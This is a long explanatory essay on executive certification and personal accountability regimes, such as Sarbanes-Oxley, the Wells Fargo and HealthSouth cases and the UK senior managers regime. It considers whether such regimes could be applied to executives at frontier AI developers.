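# Executive certification with criminal penalties as a model for AI developers

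## What a personal certification regime is

In a personal certification, a named person signs a statement about a company's accounts, controls or safety, and the law can punish that person if the statement is false. The best-known example is the certificate that chief executives of US-listed companies attach to the company's accounts. Other laws make senior people answer for a defined part of the company's work, whether or not they sign anything. Legislators have written rules of one kind or the other for banks, nuclear plants, mines and holders of personal data, often after a scandal or disaster for which nobody senior was held responsible.

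A newer question is whether the approach would suit the companies that build the most capable AI models. In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on these companies, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Why knowledge at the top is hard to prove

Most serious corporate offences require proof of what a person knew. A prosecutor who charges an executive with fraud must show, beyond reasonable doubt, that the executive knew the facts that made the conduct criminal. In a large company, one person rarely knows all of those facts. An engineer knows that a test failed, a manager knows that the schedule leaves no time to repeat it, a lawyer knows what the company told the regulator, and the chief executive has read a one-page summary. Together they know enough to recognise the fault,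 but the prosecutor may be unable to show that any senior person recognised it.

Rescuing British banks after the 2008 crisis took a public cash outlay that peaked at £133 billion. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, found that senior bankers then escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Commission, a committee of both Houses of Parliament, described an "accountability firewall" that regulators had rarely managed to penetrate. One of its members, Lord Turnbull, told the House of Lords that regulators had fined only one senior banker and had taken no action against any chief executive (Parallel Parliament, *Banking*, 2013). Another member, Baroness Kramer, recalled in a later debate that bank chiefs had told the Commission they knew nothing of the failures in their own institutions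 (Parallel Parliament, *Banking*, 2019). The members concluded that advisers had told these witnesses to plead incompetence as the alternative to pleading guilty. That is a guess about motive, and some of the witnesses may well have been ignorant, but a prosecutor cannot proceed in either case.

One response is to investigate harder. In 2015 Sally Yates, then US Deputy Attorney General, told federal prosecutors to focus on individuals from the start of a corporate case. Companies would get credit for cooperating only if they handed over all relevant facts about the people involved, according to the Department of Justice's *Individual Accountability*. Such a policy helps prosecutors establish what senior people knew, but it does nothing when bad news never reached them. Certification and similar measures work earlier, by giving a senior person a reason to find out about problems before anything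 has gone wrong.

### The four parts

A working regime has a named person, a statement or an assigned duty, a standard to measure it against, and a sanction. In some real cases, one of the four was missing.

Under the Approved Persons Regime, Britain's older system for bankers, regulators vetted people entering senior posts and could fine or ban them afterwards. But the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that banks did not in practice attribute meaningful responsibilities to anyone, so there was seldom a named individual against whom regulators could use those powers. Naming somebody too junior creates a similar problem. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* points out that, under the aviation rules of the time, only lower-level engineers and managers at Boeing had taken part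 in certifying the aircraft's safety. Those employees risked prosecution for false reports. The chief executive, who had far more say over budgets and schedules, certified the company's accounts but not the aircraft's safety.

Everyone knew who the bank chiefs Kramer described were, but they had neither vouched for the part of the bank that failed nor accepted a specific duty to supervise it, so "I did not know" was a complete answer. It is a much weaker answer from someone who has signed a statement that they reviewed the controls and found them sound.

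The standard is the part that drafters most easily neglect, and the case of Wilmington Trust, a US bank, shows the problems this can cause. The bank had to tell regulators which of its loans were "past due". No statute or regulation defined the term for a loan that had reached its final repayment date while the borrower was still paying interest, and the bank left many such loans out of its figures. By the end of 2009, it had $303.6 million in loans past their final repayment date with principal still owed. A jury convicted four former executives of making false statements and of related crimes; prosecutors had also charged one of them, David Gibson, with falsely certifying financial reports. In 2021 a federal appeals court overturned every conviction. Under its opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *United States of America v. Robert V.A. Harra, Jr*, prosecutors facing an ambiguous reporting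 rule must prove either that their reading is the only objectively reasonable one or that the statement was also false under the other reasonable reading. They had proved neither, and the court ordered acquittals on the false-statement counts and sent the conspiracy and securities fraud counts back for retrial.

David Weiss, the prosecutor in charge, objected in the *Statement of U.S. Attorney David C. Weiss* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware) that this protects a defendant who never believed the innocent reading and meant to lie all along. The judges reasoned that falsity and intent are separate elements of the crime, so a wish to deceive does not make a defensible statement false. If a certificate uses a vague standard, a prosecution can therefore fail even when the evidence of bad faith is good.

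A recent AI agreement has no sanction. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes an accord signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord has named signatories and a written text, but it is voluntary, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Signatories who ignore it may damage their reputations, but a prosecutor could not charge them under it. Critics also found its language vague, which suggests that it lacks a standard as well.

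### Three designs

Existing laws combine the four parts in three ways, which differ mainly in what the authorities must prove.

Under the first design, a person signs a statement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive of a listed US company to certify that its accounts are accurate and its internal financial controls adequate. A knowingly false certificate carries a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The offence is signing the false statement, whether or not anybody later loses money. An executive who truthfully reports that the controls are poor has not committed it. Since no chief executive can check every entry in the books, companies commonly collect signed statements from subordinates, called sub-certifications, for the chief executive to rely on.

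The second design is assigned responsibility, in which a company records in writing, in advance, which senior person answers for each part of its work. The main example is the UK senior managers regime, in force in finance since 2016. If a bank's records name one executive as responsible for its defences against money laundering and those defences fail, the regulator knows whose conduct to examine, even if nobody made a false statement. In its response to the Commission's proposals, the Bank of England (2013) adopted the Commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". An executive who delegates the work remains responsible for it. Someone who took reasonable steps to prevent the failure has a defence, so this is not strict liability, which means punishment regardless of fault. The Bank of England also warned in 2013 that proving an individual's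 responsibility would "not be straightforward".

The third design makes a person liable for knowingly authorising a violation by the company. Section 110(c) of the US mine safety law works this way, and would apply to a manager who sends miners under a roof that he knows lacks the required supports. This design requires no signature or advance record, but the authorities must still prove what the individual knew, which is the difficulty described at the start. It therefore probably reaches supervisors close to the work more easily than executives far from it.

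### Kinds of sanction

Criminal penalties are prison sentences and fines that a court imposes after proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil fines come from a regulator or a court on a lower standard of proof, usually that the violation is more likely than not. A ban removes the person from a profession or industry. Clawback recovers pay the person has received, and a related measure cancels deferred pay before it is due. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended combining all of these. It proposed deferring some of bankers' pay for up to ten years, using regulators' existing powers to fine and ban, and creating a crime of reckless misconduct (conscious disregard of a serious risk) that could carry a prison sentence. Civil proceedings could then recover what the banker had earned while behaving recklessly.

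Carrie Tolstedt's case shows how the sanctions combine in practice. Tolstedt ran the retail business of Wells Fargo, a US bank whose sales figures included accounts that customers had not authorised. The Department of Justice announced that she had agreed to plead guilty to one count of obstructing a bank examination and, in a parallel settlement with the banking regulator, had accepted a $17 million civil penalty and a ban from the industry. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation, six months of home confinement and a $100,000 fine, with no prison term, as Compliance Week reported in *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role*. The US markets regulator, the SEC, separately brought a civil fraud suit against her and alleged that she had signed misleading sub-certifications, which were not the basis of her criminal conviction. The former chief executive, John Stumpf,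 settled with the SEC for $2.5 million.

### What an AI executive might sign

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using more computing power than a legal threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as large and has heavier duties. The European Union presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes frontier developers as highly opaque about their testing and safety practices, so the checking falls largely to the developers themselves and to evaluators they hire. Under a certification regime, most of the people able to contradict a false statement would therefore work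 for the signatory or be paid by the company.

A safety framework is a developer's document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. California law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. The framework must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, how the company protects the model's files from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. An executive could certify that the company had followed its framework, but the certificate would be only as demanding as the framework, which the company writes itself. Illinois has added a yearly independent audit, but the auditors test compliance with the company's own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

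California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Financial accounts mostly describe what has already happened, whereas a statement about catastrophic risk is a forecast. A certification regime could safely require an executive to sign that the company had run its risk assessments and reported the results accurately, since that is a matter of fact on the day of signing. A signed statement that the risk is acceptably low would be an opinion, and much harder to prove false. California already forbids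 developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and enforces its law with civil penalties. The prohibition applies to the developer and does not require a named officer to sign.

### How to read a low number of prosecutions

To judge any of these regimes, it helps to ask how often the authorities charged anyone and whether conduct changed. The number of charges is ambiguous because it equals the number of violations, multiplied by the share that investigators discover, multiplied by the share of discovered cases that prosecutors can and do bring. Suppose that executives sign 10,000 certificates and prosecutors charge two people. That could mean that ten certificates were false and prosecutors charged a fifth of the offenders, in which case the law is deterring nearly everyone. It could also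 mean that 1,000 were false and prosecutors charged one in 500, in which case the offence is close to unusable.

Distinguishing these possibilities requires a measure of violations that does not depend on prosecutors, such as corrected accounts, accident records, inspections or whistleblower reports. British banking had plenty of such evidence. Enforcement against senior people was unusual "despite multiple banking failures", in the words of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, so the low count there cannot have meant that the rules were deterring misconduct. When prosecutors do bring cases, a run of acquittals or reversals on one point, like the undefined term in the Wilmington Trust case, indicates a defect in the offence. A count of convictions for false certification can also miss people whom the authorities punished by other means, such as Tolstedt.

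The Regulatory Review cites a 2006 survey in which 68% of auditors said that the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate had improved the integrity of financial reporting, and treats this as a sign that the requirement prevents fraud. The survey is decent evidence that behaviour changed inside companies, but it measured what auditors believed rather than how many frauds occurred. The Act also changed much else about auditing at the same time. It would be stronger evidence to compare misstatements before and after the law, both in companies it covered and in similar ones it did not.

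Certification can also make conduct worse, because a penalty for knowingly certifying something false gives signatories some reason to avoid learning the truth. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

For AI, an independent measure will be hard to get. Catastrophes are rare, so several years without one would be weak evidence that certificates were true. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which will provide a count that does not depend on prosecutors. But the figures will be anonymous and aggregated, and will come largely from developers' own reports, so a rise could mean either more incidents or more candid reporting.

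## Having the chief executive sign the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large US companies. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to sign two certificates. The SEC enforces the longer one, required by section 302, through civil cases. The shorter one, required by section 906, carries prison terms.

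### The section 302 certificate

In the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Congress told the SEC to write rules requiring a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify six things in every annual and quarterly report. One is that, as far as they know, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, meaning a fact that a reasonable investor would consider important.

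| Subject | What the signatory certifies | Only as far as the signatory knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Review | I have reviewed the report. | No |
| Misstatement | The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. | Yes |
| Fair presentation | The financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects. | Yes |
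| Internal controls | I am responsible for the controls. I have designed them so that people in the company bring material information to me, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and given my conclusions in it. | No |
| Problems | I have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by management or by employees with a significant role in the controls. | No |
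| Changes | I have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after I evaluated them. | No |

Executives certify that, as far as they know, the accounts contain no misstatements and present the company's finances fairly. If they honestly believe accounts that turn out to be false, they have still certified truthfully on both points. The rest of the certificate mostly concerns their own acts, such as reading the report and telling the auditors about any fraud, and people generally know whether they have done these things. In signing the part on internal controls, executives also claim to have set up a way of learning about problems.

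One SEC complaint shows how the review clause can work. According to Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, the SEC accused a chief executive named Kushner of signing both a company filing and the certificate without having read either. The complaint also alleged wildly inaccurate accounts and forged auditors' reports, but Posner points out that the SEC could charge an executive with signing without reading in much less extreme cases. To prove that charge, the SEC would not have to show that the executive knew any particular figure was wrong.

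### The section 906 certificate

Section 906 requires a written statement with each periodic report that contains financial statements. The two officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's condition and results. An officer who certifies this knowing that it is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For an officer who does so "willfully", the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. Prosecutors have conceded that the higher tier requires proof that the officer also knew the law forbade the act, according to Salky and Rosman (2004), in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?*

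The criminal certificate, under section 906, does not mention internal controls. A chief executive who signs accurate accounts but lies about having evaluated the controls breaches the section 302 certificate, but a prosecutor using section 906 would have to argue that the lie kept the report from "fully" complying with the 1934 Act. The prosecutor could instead charge the older offence of wilfully making false statements in SEC filings. Anyone drafting an AI certificate who wants criminal penalties for lies about testing or security procedures should therefore put those procedures into the criminal offence itself.

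Section 906 also punishes false certificates but sets no penalty for refusing to provide one. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2003), the Justice Department said it could prosecute a wilful failure to file under the general penalties of the securities laws. Salky and Rosman point out that an executive who knows a report is wrong can lawfully hold it back until it is right. The statutory fine for late filing was $100 a day, although the market's reaction could cost the company far more.

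"Fairly presents" is a broader test than compliance with generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules for preparing accounts, and the SEC believed Congress intended this. In theory, an executive could therefore commit the offence by signing accounts that follow every accounting rule but still mislead. Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to stand trial under section 906, argued that the phrase was too vague for a criminal law. He asked the court twice to dismiss the certification charges for vagueness, but it refused both times, according to New England Biz Law Update (2005).

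Salky and Rosman, both defence lawyers, had expected him to lose. A law addressed to specialists can use their technical vocabulary, and finance chiefs already used "fairly presented" in the letters they gave their auditors. Section 906 took its key terms from a profession that had already defined them. A certificate that an AI model is "safe in all material respects" would have no established definition to rely on.

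### How information reaches the signatory

In its rules under the Act, the SEC distinguished two kinds of procedure. Internal controls over financial reporting keep the books accurate, for example by stopping the employee who approves a payment from also recording it. Disclosure controls are broader. They get everything the company must tell investors to senior executives in time for them to decide what to publish. Investors may need to know about a factory fire even if last quarter's books are correct. A disclosure control for fires might require the plant manager to tell the legal department the same day, and the legal department to tell whoever is drafting the next report.

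Section 404 also requires management to assess the internal controls as of the end of each financial year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must then examine that assessment and report on it. Smaller companies, and recently listed ones that qualify as "emerging growth" companies, do not need the auditor's report, so their executives still sign the section 302 certificate but no outsider has to test the controls.

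The Heritage Foundation's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* objects that section 404 duplicates part of section 302 and has been costly. Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that a reassessment of the auditor's role was overdue. Management's own assessment does duplicate section 302 work, since the same people evaluate the same controls under both sections. But the auditor's report gives someone outside the chain of command a reason to look for weaknesses that the signatory has missed or would rather not mention.

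Companies adopted sub-certification on their own initiative, as the Act does not require it. In a company with a division that sells machinery, for example, the division's finance manager signs a statement a few days before the quarterly report is due. It says that the sales figures are complete, that she knows of no side agreement allowing customers to return the machines, and that she has listed every weakness she found in the controls. The head of the division signs a similar statement. Staff at headquarters, often sitting as a "disclosure committee", look into anything the managers reported and brief the chief executive and the finance chief, who then sign for the whole company.

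Sub-certification moves knowledge upwards because the company asks the person most likely to know, at a time when a false answer is risky. It also leaves a record. If the finance manager reports a side agreement, the chief executive can hardly claim later that nobody mentioned it. If she conceals the agreement, her clean statement helps the chief executive show an honest belief in the accounts. The process can therefore still protect the chief executive when it provides little information, as happens when managers sign the same form every quarter without checking anything, or when the company asks people too senior to know the details.

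Sub-certification also fails when the people signing are part of the fraud, as the SEC alleged of Carrie Tolstedt at Wells Fargo. Companies can reduce this risk by collecting statements from several levels and from staff outside the reporting line, such as internal auditors. They also need to decide in advance what happens when a manager refuses to sign, since a refusal may be the most useful information the process produces.

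### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, an Alabama company, ran rehabilitation hospitals across the United States, and its executives overstated its profits for years. All five men who had served as its finance chief eventually pleaded guilty. Two of them, William Owens and Weston Smith, admitted in 2003 to violating the new certification law. In October that year, a federal grand jury charged Scrushy, the company's founder and former chief executive.

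Three counts in the indictment rested on section 906. According to Salky and Rosman, one accused Scrushy of wilfully certifying a false report for the second quarter of 2002. Another accused him of causing the then chief executive and finance chief to certify a false report for the following quarter. The last alleged that he had tried to get the finance chief to certify a false amended report in March 2003. Prosecutors thus charged Scrushy both for certifying a report himself and for directing others to certify. An AI law would need the same reach if a founder or controlling shareholder could leave the signing to somebody else.

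In 2005, a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted Scrushy on every charge. Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* did not attribute the acquittal to the certification offence in particular. The jurors had about three dozen charges and a 37-page verdict form, and one lawyer, Steven Smith, thought the charges had "all kind of blended together". Another, Timothy Hoeffner, said that jurors who believed Scrushy knew of the fraud would naturally have found the certificate false too.

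Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, which a chief executive could otherwise have disputed. But as Hoeffner's remark indicates, it did not prove that he knew they were false. To prove that, prosecutors needed the same evidence as in an ordinary fraud trial, and they did not persuade the jury, even though many people who had worked under Scrushy had pleaded guilty.

### Counting the convictions

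The most useful published count of convictions under section 906 covers only the first five years. By July 2007, a federal task force on corporate fraud had recorded 1,236 convictions, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. Plourd (2007) reports that only three of the finance chiefs, Owens and Smith of HealthSouth and Steven Garfinkel of DVI, were convicted of directly violating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

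Prosecutors have used the offence since then. In 2017, a jury convicted Brian Block, the finance chief of the property company American Realty Capital Properties, on six counts, including two of false certification, according to GlobeSt's *Former American Realty Capital Partners CFO Sentenced for Accounting Fraud* (2017). Block had inflated "adjusted funds from operations", a measure that investors use to judge property companies but that the accounting rules do not define. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and fined him $100,000. Prosecutors had asked for at least seven years, according to InvestmentNews' *Brian Block sentenced to 18 months in prison* (2017). David Gibson of Wilmington Trust also faced a false-certification charge, but an appeals court overturned his convictions.

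That makes at least four finance chiefs convicted of the offence by 2017. The task force's figure of three excludes any convicted chief executives, cases handled by other prosecutors (including those of the finance chiefs of Enron and WorldCom), and defendants who were charged with false certification but pleaded guilty to something else. For the years after 2007, the count includes only cases that attracted attention individually.

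Even allowing for these gaps, the number is tiny. Thousands of companies file four reports a year, each with two signatories, so executives have signed tens of thousands of section 906 certificates every year since 2002. Honesty alone cannot explain so few convictions, because prosecutors did convict executives of fraud, and a finance chief who knowingly falsifies a listed company's quarterly accounts will normally have signed a false certificate too. Some of the 53 on the task force's list could not have committed the offence, since their frauds ended before the Act took effect or did not involve a listed company's accounts. But the task force's members convicted far more executives of fraud than of false certification, and they continued to have a choice of charges.

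### Why prosecutors charge fraud instead

The same Act created a broader crime, section 1348 of the federal criminal code, which punishes anyone who knowingly carries out a scheme to defraud investors in a listed company. The maximum sentence is 25 years in prison, five more than the higher tier of section 906. According to Justice Department guidance, prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant used the post or telecommunications, which the older fraud statutes require. Plourd reports that this crime played a role in more than 50 of the task force's cases. Prosecutors still use it regularly. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 1348*, a page from a Syracuse University project that compiles federal records, shows 25 prosecutions and 11 convictions under it between October 2025 and June 2026.

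A fraud charge also covers more people and more conduct. It can reach a sales director who invented orders but never signed a certificate, and it can cover lies in press releases and investor calls as well as in the quarterly report. A prosecutor who has proved such a scheme has usually proved the false certificate too, so a separate certification charge may add nothing to the sentence and may even do some harm. After Scrushy's acquittal, Steven Smith advised prosecutors to bring fewer charges.

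Besides, lying in an SEC filing was already a crime. Before 2002, a person who knowingly and wilfully filed a false report could receive ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, as Salky and Rosman note, and the Act increased those penalties too. Michael Palleschi, the former chief executive of FTE Networks, recently received 12 years after admitting crimes that included conspiracy to commit fraud, false statements in SEC filings and improperly influencing audits, according to the Justice Department's *Former CEO Of Public Telecommunications Company Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison*.

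Section 906 is therefore largely redundant as a tool for prosecutors. It might still deter executives, because signing reminds them four times a year that they could personally face a specific prison term. But it is redundant because US securities law gives prosecutors several other ways to punish the same lie, and AI safety law gives them far fewer. A false certificate about a model's safety tests might deceive regulators and the public without defrauding any investor, in which case the certification offence could be the main criminal charge available.

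### How the SEC uses the certificates

The SEC enforces the section 302 certificate through Rule 13a-14. For years, it was unclear whether signing a false certificate broke the rule or whether the rule required only a signature. The leading case concerns Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water. Both left in 2008, and the company then corrected its accounts for 2006 and 2007. The SEC sued both men for fraud and false certification, and sought to recover some of their pay.

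A trial judge held in 2012 that Rule 13a-14 gave the SEC no claim against the two men. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in August 2016 and sent the case back for a jury trial, according to A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Supports Expansive Interpretation Of SOX 304* (2016). Simpson Thacher's *Rule 13a-14 Provides the SEC with a Cause of Action* (2016) reports that the appeals court allowed the SEC to sue executives who certify false or misleading statements as well as those who fail to certify. In the court's view, executives who sign must have a sufficient basis for believing the certificate is accurate. The majority declined to decide what state of mind the SEC must prove. The third judge would have required at least recklessness, according to JD Supra.

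In *SEC v. Jensen*, the court also decided whose misconduct triggers section 304, the Act's clawback provision. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, section 304 requires its chief executive and finance chief to repay the company any bonus or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after it first published the false accounts, and any profit from selling its shares in that period. Jensen and Tekulve argued that this applied only if the misconduct was their own, but the court held that misconduct by anyone at the company was enough.

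Under section 304, a chief executive who receives a $1 million bonus in the relevant year and makes $2 million by selling shares could owe $3 million because a regional manager invented sales without the chief executive's knowledge. A certificate could not have that effect on an honest signatory, because its statements about the accounts cover only what the signatory knows. Clawback without personal fault gives executives a reason to prevent fraud that they would otherwise never have heard about. It also gives them a reason to resist a restatement, since the company's decision to correct its accounts triggers the repayment. An AI law that copied section 304 would need an equally definite trigger, preferably one outside the executives' control.

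The SEC has made little use of the certificates. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, examined more than two decades of enforcement and found almost no cases against executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), counts fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. By comparison, the SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year and 583 in 2024. Nearly all the certification claims were added to fraud cases, mostly at small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg found only one case in which the SEC had sued solely over a knowingly false certificate, and none based on negligence alone. Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, found the same pattern in the previous five years of cases.

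Steinberg and Steinberg argue that section 302 covers careless as well as deliberate false certification, and they call the SEC's restraint a deliberate policy choice. The figures confirm the restraint, but legal uncertainty may explain some of it. *Jensen* left open whether carelessness is enough, and a case based only on carelessness would require a court to decide. They also find that the SEC settles claims of careless certification but adds a fraud claim when a defendant fights, which is consistent with wanting to avoid that ruling. Whatever the cause, executives of large companies have had little reason to fear a certification case unless there was fraud. Accounting enforcement has since declined further, with the SEC starting only 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, 68% fewer than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*.

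### The sworn statements of August 2002

The small number of prosecutions would matter less if signing had made executives more careful. One place to look for that effect is an SEC order issued before the Act was passed. In June 2002, the SEC told the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies, each with annual revenue of at least $1.2 billion, to swear that their latest annual reports and any later updates were accurate and complete (Journal of Accountancy, 2002).

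The deadline for 691 of these companies was 14 August. Officers of all but one, which was in bankruptcy liquidation, filed a statement or obtained an extension, according to Mondo Visione's *SEC Staff Completes Processing of CEO, CFO Statements*. At 16 companies, or 2.3% of those due that day, the officers filed explanations or differently worded statements instead of the full certificate, according to vLex's *SEC staff completes processing of CEO, CFO statements*. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, said the exercise had achieved the desired effect.

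The most interesting result is that the order made the 16 companies disclose that they could not fully vouch for their accounts. Investors could not have learned this if every company had signed automatically. The other companies' signatures are less informative. HealthSouth's second-quarter certificate from the same summer was false, so a high rate of signing is poor evidence of honest accounts.

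Economists tested whether the sworn statements gave investors new information by checking whether share prices moved when executives signed or declined to sign. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied the companies covered by the order and concluded that the market did not react to certification. Beverly Hirtle (2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies among them and found that their shares rose unusually when their executives certified. Outsiders find banks' accounts particularly hard to read, which may be why certification mattered more to their investors.

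Neither result shows whether executives behaved differently. Investors may have already worked out which companies had doubtful accounts, in which case prices would not have moved even if executives had spent weeks checking the books before signing. The order also covered reports that companies had already published, whereas the certificates under the Act are meant to change how executives prepare future reports.

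### What happened to companies' accounts

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys looked at conduct more directly in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). They distinguished two ways of making profits look better. In accrual-based earnings management, a company adjusts its estimates, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. In real earnings management, it changes what it does, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring forward next quarter's sales. They estimated both from company accounts going back to 1987, by measuring how far each company's figures departed from what its business would normally produce.

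Accrual-based earnings management rose until 2002 and fell after the Act, while real earnings management had been declining and then increased. This suggests that executives moved from a method that had become dangerous to one that the certificates do not cover. A company that cuts its research budget to meet a profit target can report the cut accurately, and its chief executive can truthfully sign the accounts. Similarly, if an AI developer's executives had to certify the tests on a finished model, they might leave more of the risky work in stages that the certificate does not cover, such as use of the model inside the company during development.

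But this is a comparison over time, without a group of similar companies that the law didn't cover. The scandals at Enron and WorldCom would probably have made executives and auditors more cautious about estimates even if Congress had done nothing. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved since the Act, but found only weak evidence that the Act had caused the improvement.

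People who worked under the new rules did think that the certificate made a difference. Besides the 2006 survey of auditors, The Regulatory Review cites a similar survey of company directors, who thought that the certificate had made chief executives more diligent. One director said that "now the CEO also wants a good audit", whereas responsibility had previously been passed around. These answers at least concern the certificate itself, whose effect is hard to isolate in the statistical studies, and directors work closely with chief executives. But directors and auditors also have an interest in believing that reporting improved while they were overseeing it.

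### Why the effect of signing is hard to isolate

The certificate was one of many reforms in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, groups it with three others: independent audit committees, limits on the other services auditors may sell to their clients, and restrictions on company loans to executives. The Act also introduced a new board to oversee auditors, the section 404 audits, clawback and tougher criminal penalties. If accounts became more honest after 2002, any of these reforms or the shock of the scandals could be responsible.

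*The certification effect of new legislation* compares companies inside and outside a rule, using a temporary and largely arbitrary exemption from one key provision of the Act. After the Act, the exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executives after announcing a restatement. The researchers attribute this to a kind of official approval that other companies gained by meeting the full requirements, which reduced the pressure on them to act after misconduct. "Certification" in the title refers to that approval, not to executives' signatures. The result is still a warning for anyone designing a signing regime, because formal compliance may protect senior executives.

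Congress exempted smaller companies from the auditor's report on controls but not from the certificates, so no group of listed US companies went through the other reforms without certificates. A legislature introducing certificates for AI developers could make their effect easier to isolate by applying them to some developers a year or two before others, or by introducing outside audits at a different time. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the data would still be limited, but observers could at least see which change came first.

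### Extending the model to aircraft

After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese proposed in The Regulatory Review that Congress require a similar certificate in aviation. The chief executive of an aircraft manufacturer would certify the safety of its aircraft, and perhaps its internal safety controls, as chief executives already do for accounts and financial controls. They argued that civil damages were not enough because victims can claim them only after an accident and the chief executive does not personally pay them.

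They anticipate the objection that no chief executive has the time or expertise to review hundreds of technical tests. They reply that the same is true of bookkeeping entries, and that Boeing's chief executive at the time had degrees in aerospace engineering and aeronautics but presumably knew less about accounting. The reply is partly persuasive. In both cases, a chief executive can choose capable people, give them enough time and money, and make sure that staff report bad news to the top.

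Blazer and Coglianese assume, however, that certification worked in finance, relying on the surveys of auditors and directors. They also assume that somebody in the company knows of the danger and that signing would bring it to the chief executive's attention. If the 737 MAX's engineers had sincerely judged its faulty design to be safe, the chief executive could have signed truthfully and the aircraft would still have crashed. Sub-certificates would not help much in that case, since the engineers and managers who certified the aircraft already risked prosecution for false reports.

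Aviation has detailed safety rules, so a certificate of compliance would be much more definite than one for AI. But Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a version of a design that regulators first approved in 1967, not as a new aircraft. A chief executive could certify that it complied with the rules for a modified design without addressing whether it should have counted as new. Certifying that the aircraft was safe would require a judgement about future flights.

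A company can also go on trading while it corrects accounts that its chief executive has refused to sign, whereas a manufacturer presumably could not deliver an aircraft without a signed safety certificate. The chief executive could then stop an unsafe product by refusing to sign, but every delayed delivery would add to the pressure to sign. An AI developer's chief executive who had to sign before a model's release would face much the same pressure, as competitors would be releasing models in the meantime.

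## Assigning responsibility in advance in UK finance

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an executive can sign false accounts without breaking the law if he honestly believes them, however badly he ran the department that produced them. Under the UK senior managers regime, regulators can fine or ban him if he did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in his assigned part of the business. They do not have to prove that he lied or knew about the breach. A separate criminal offence, section 36, covers senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail.

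### How the regime works

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published its proposals in June 2013, and Parliament enacted the core of them that December in the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*. The resulting regime applied to banks from March 2016 and to most regulated financial companies by 2021. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how companies treat customers and markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound.

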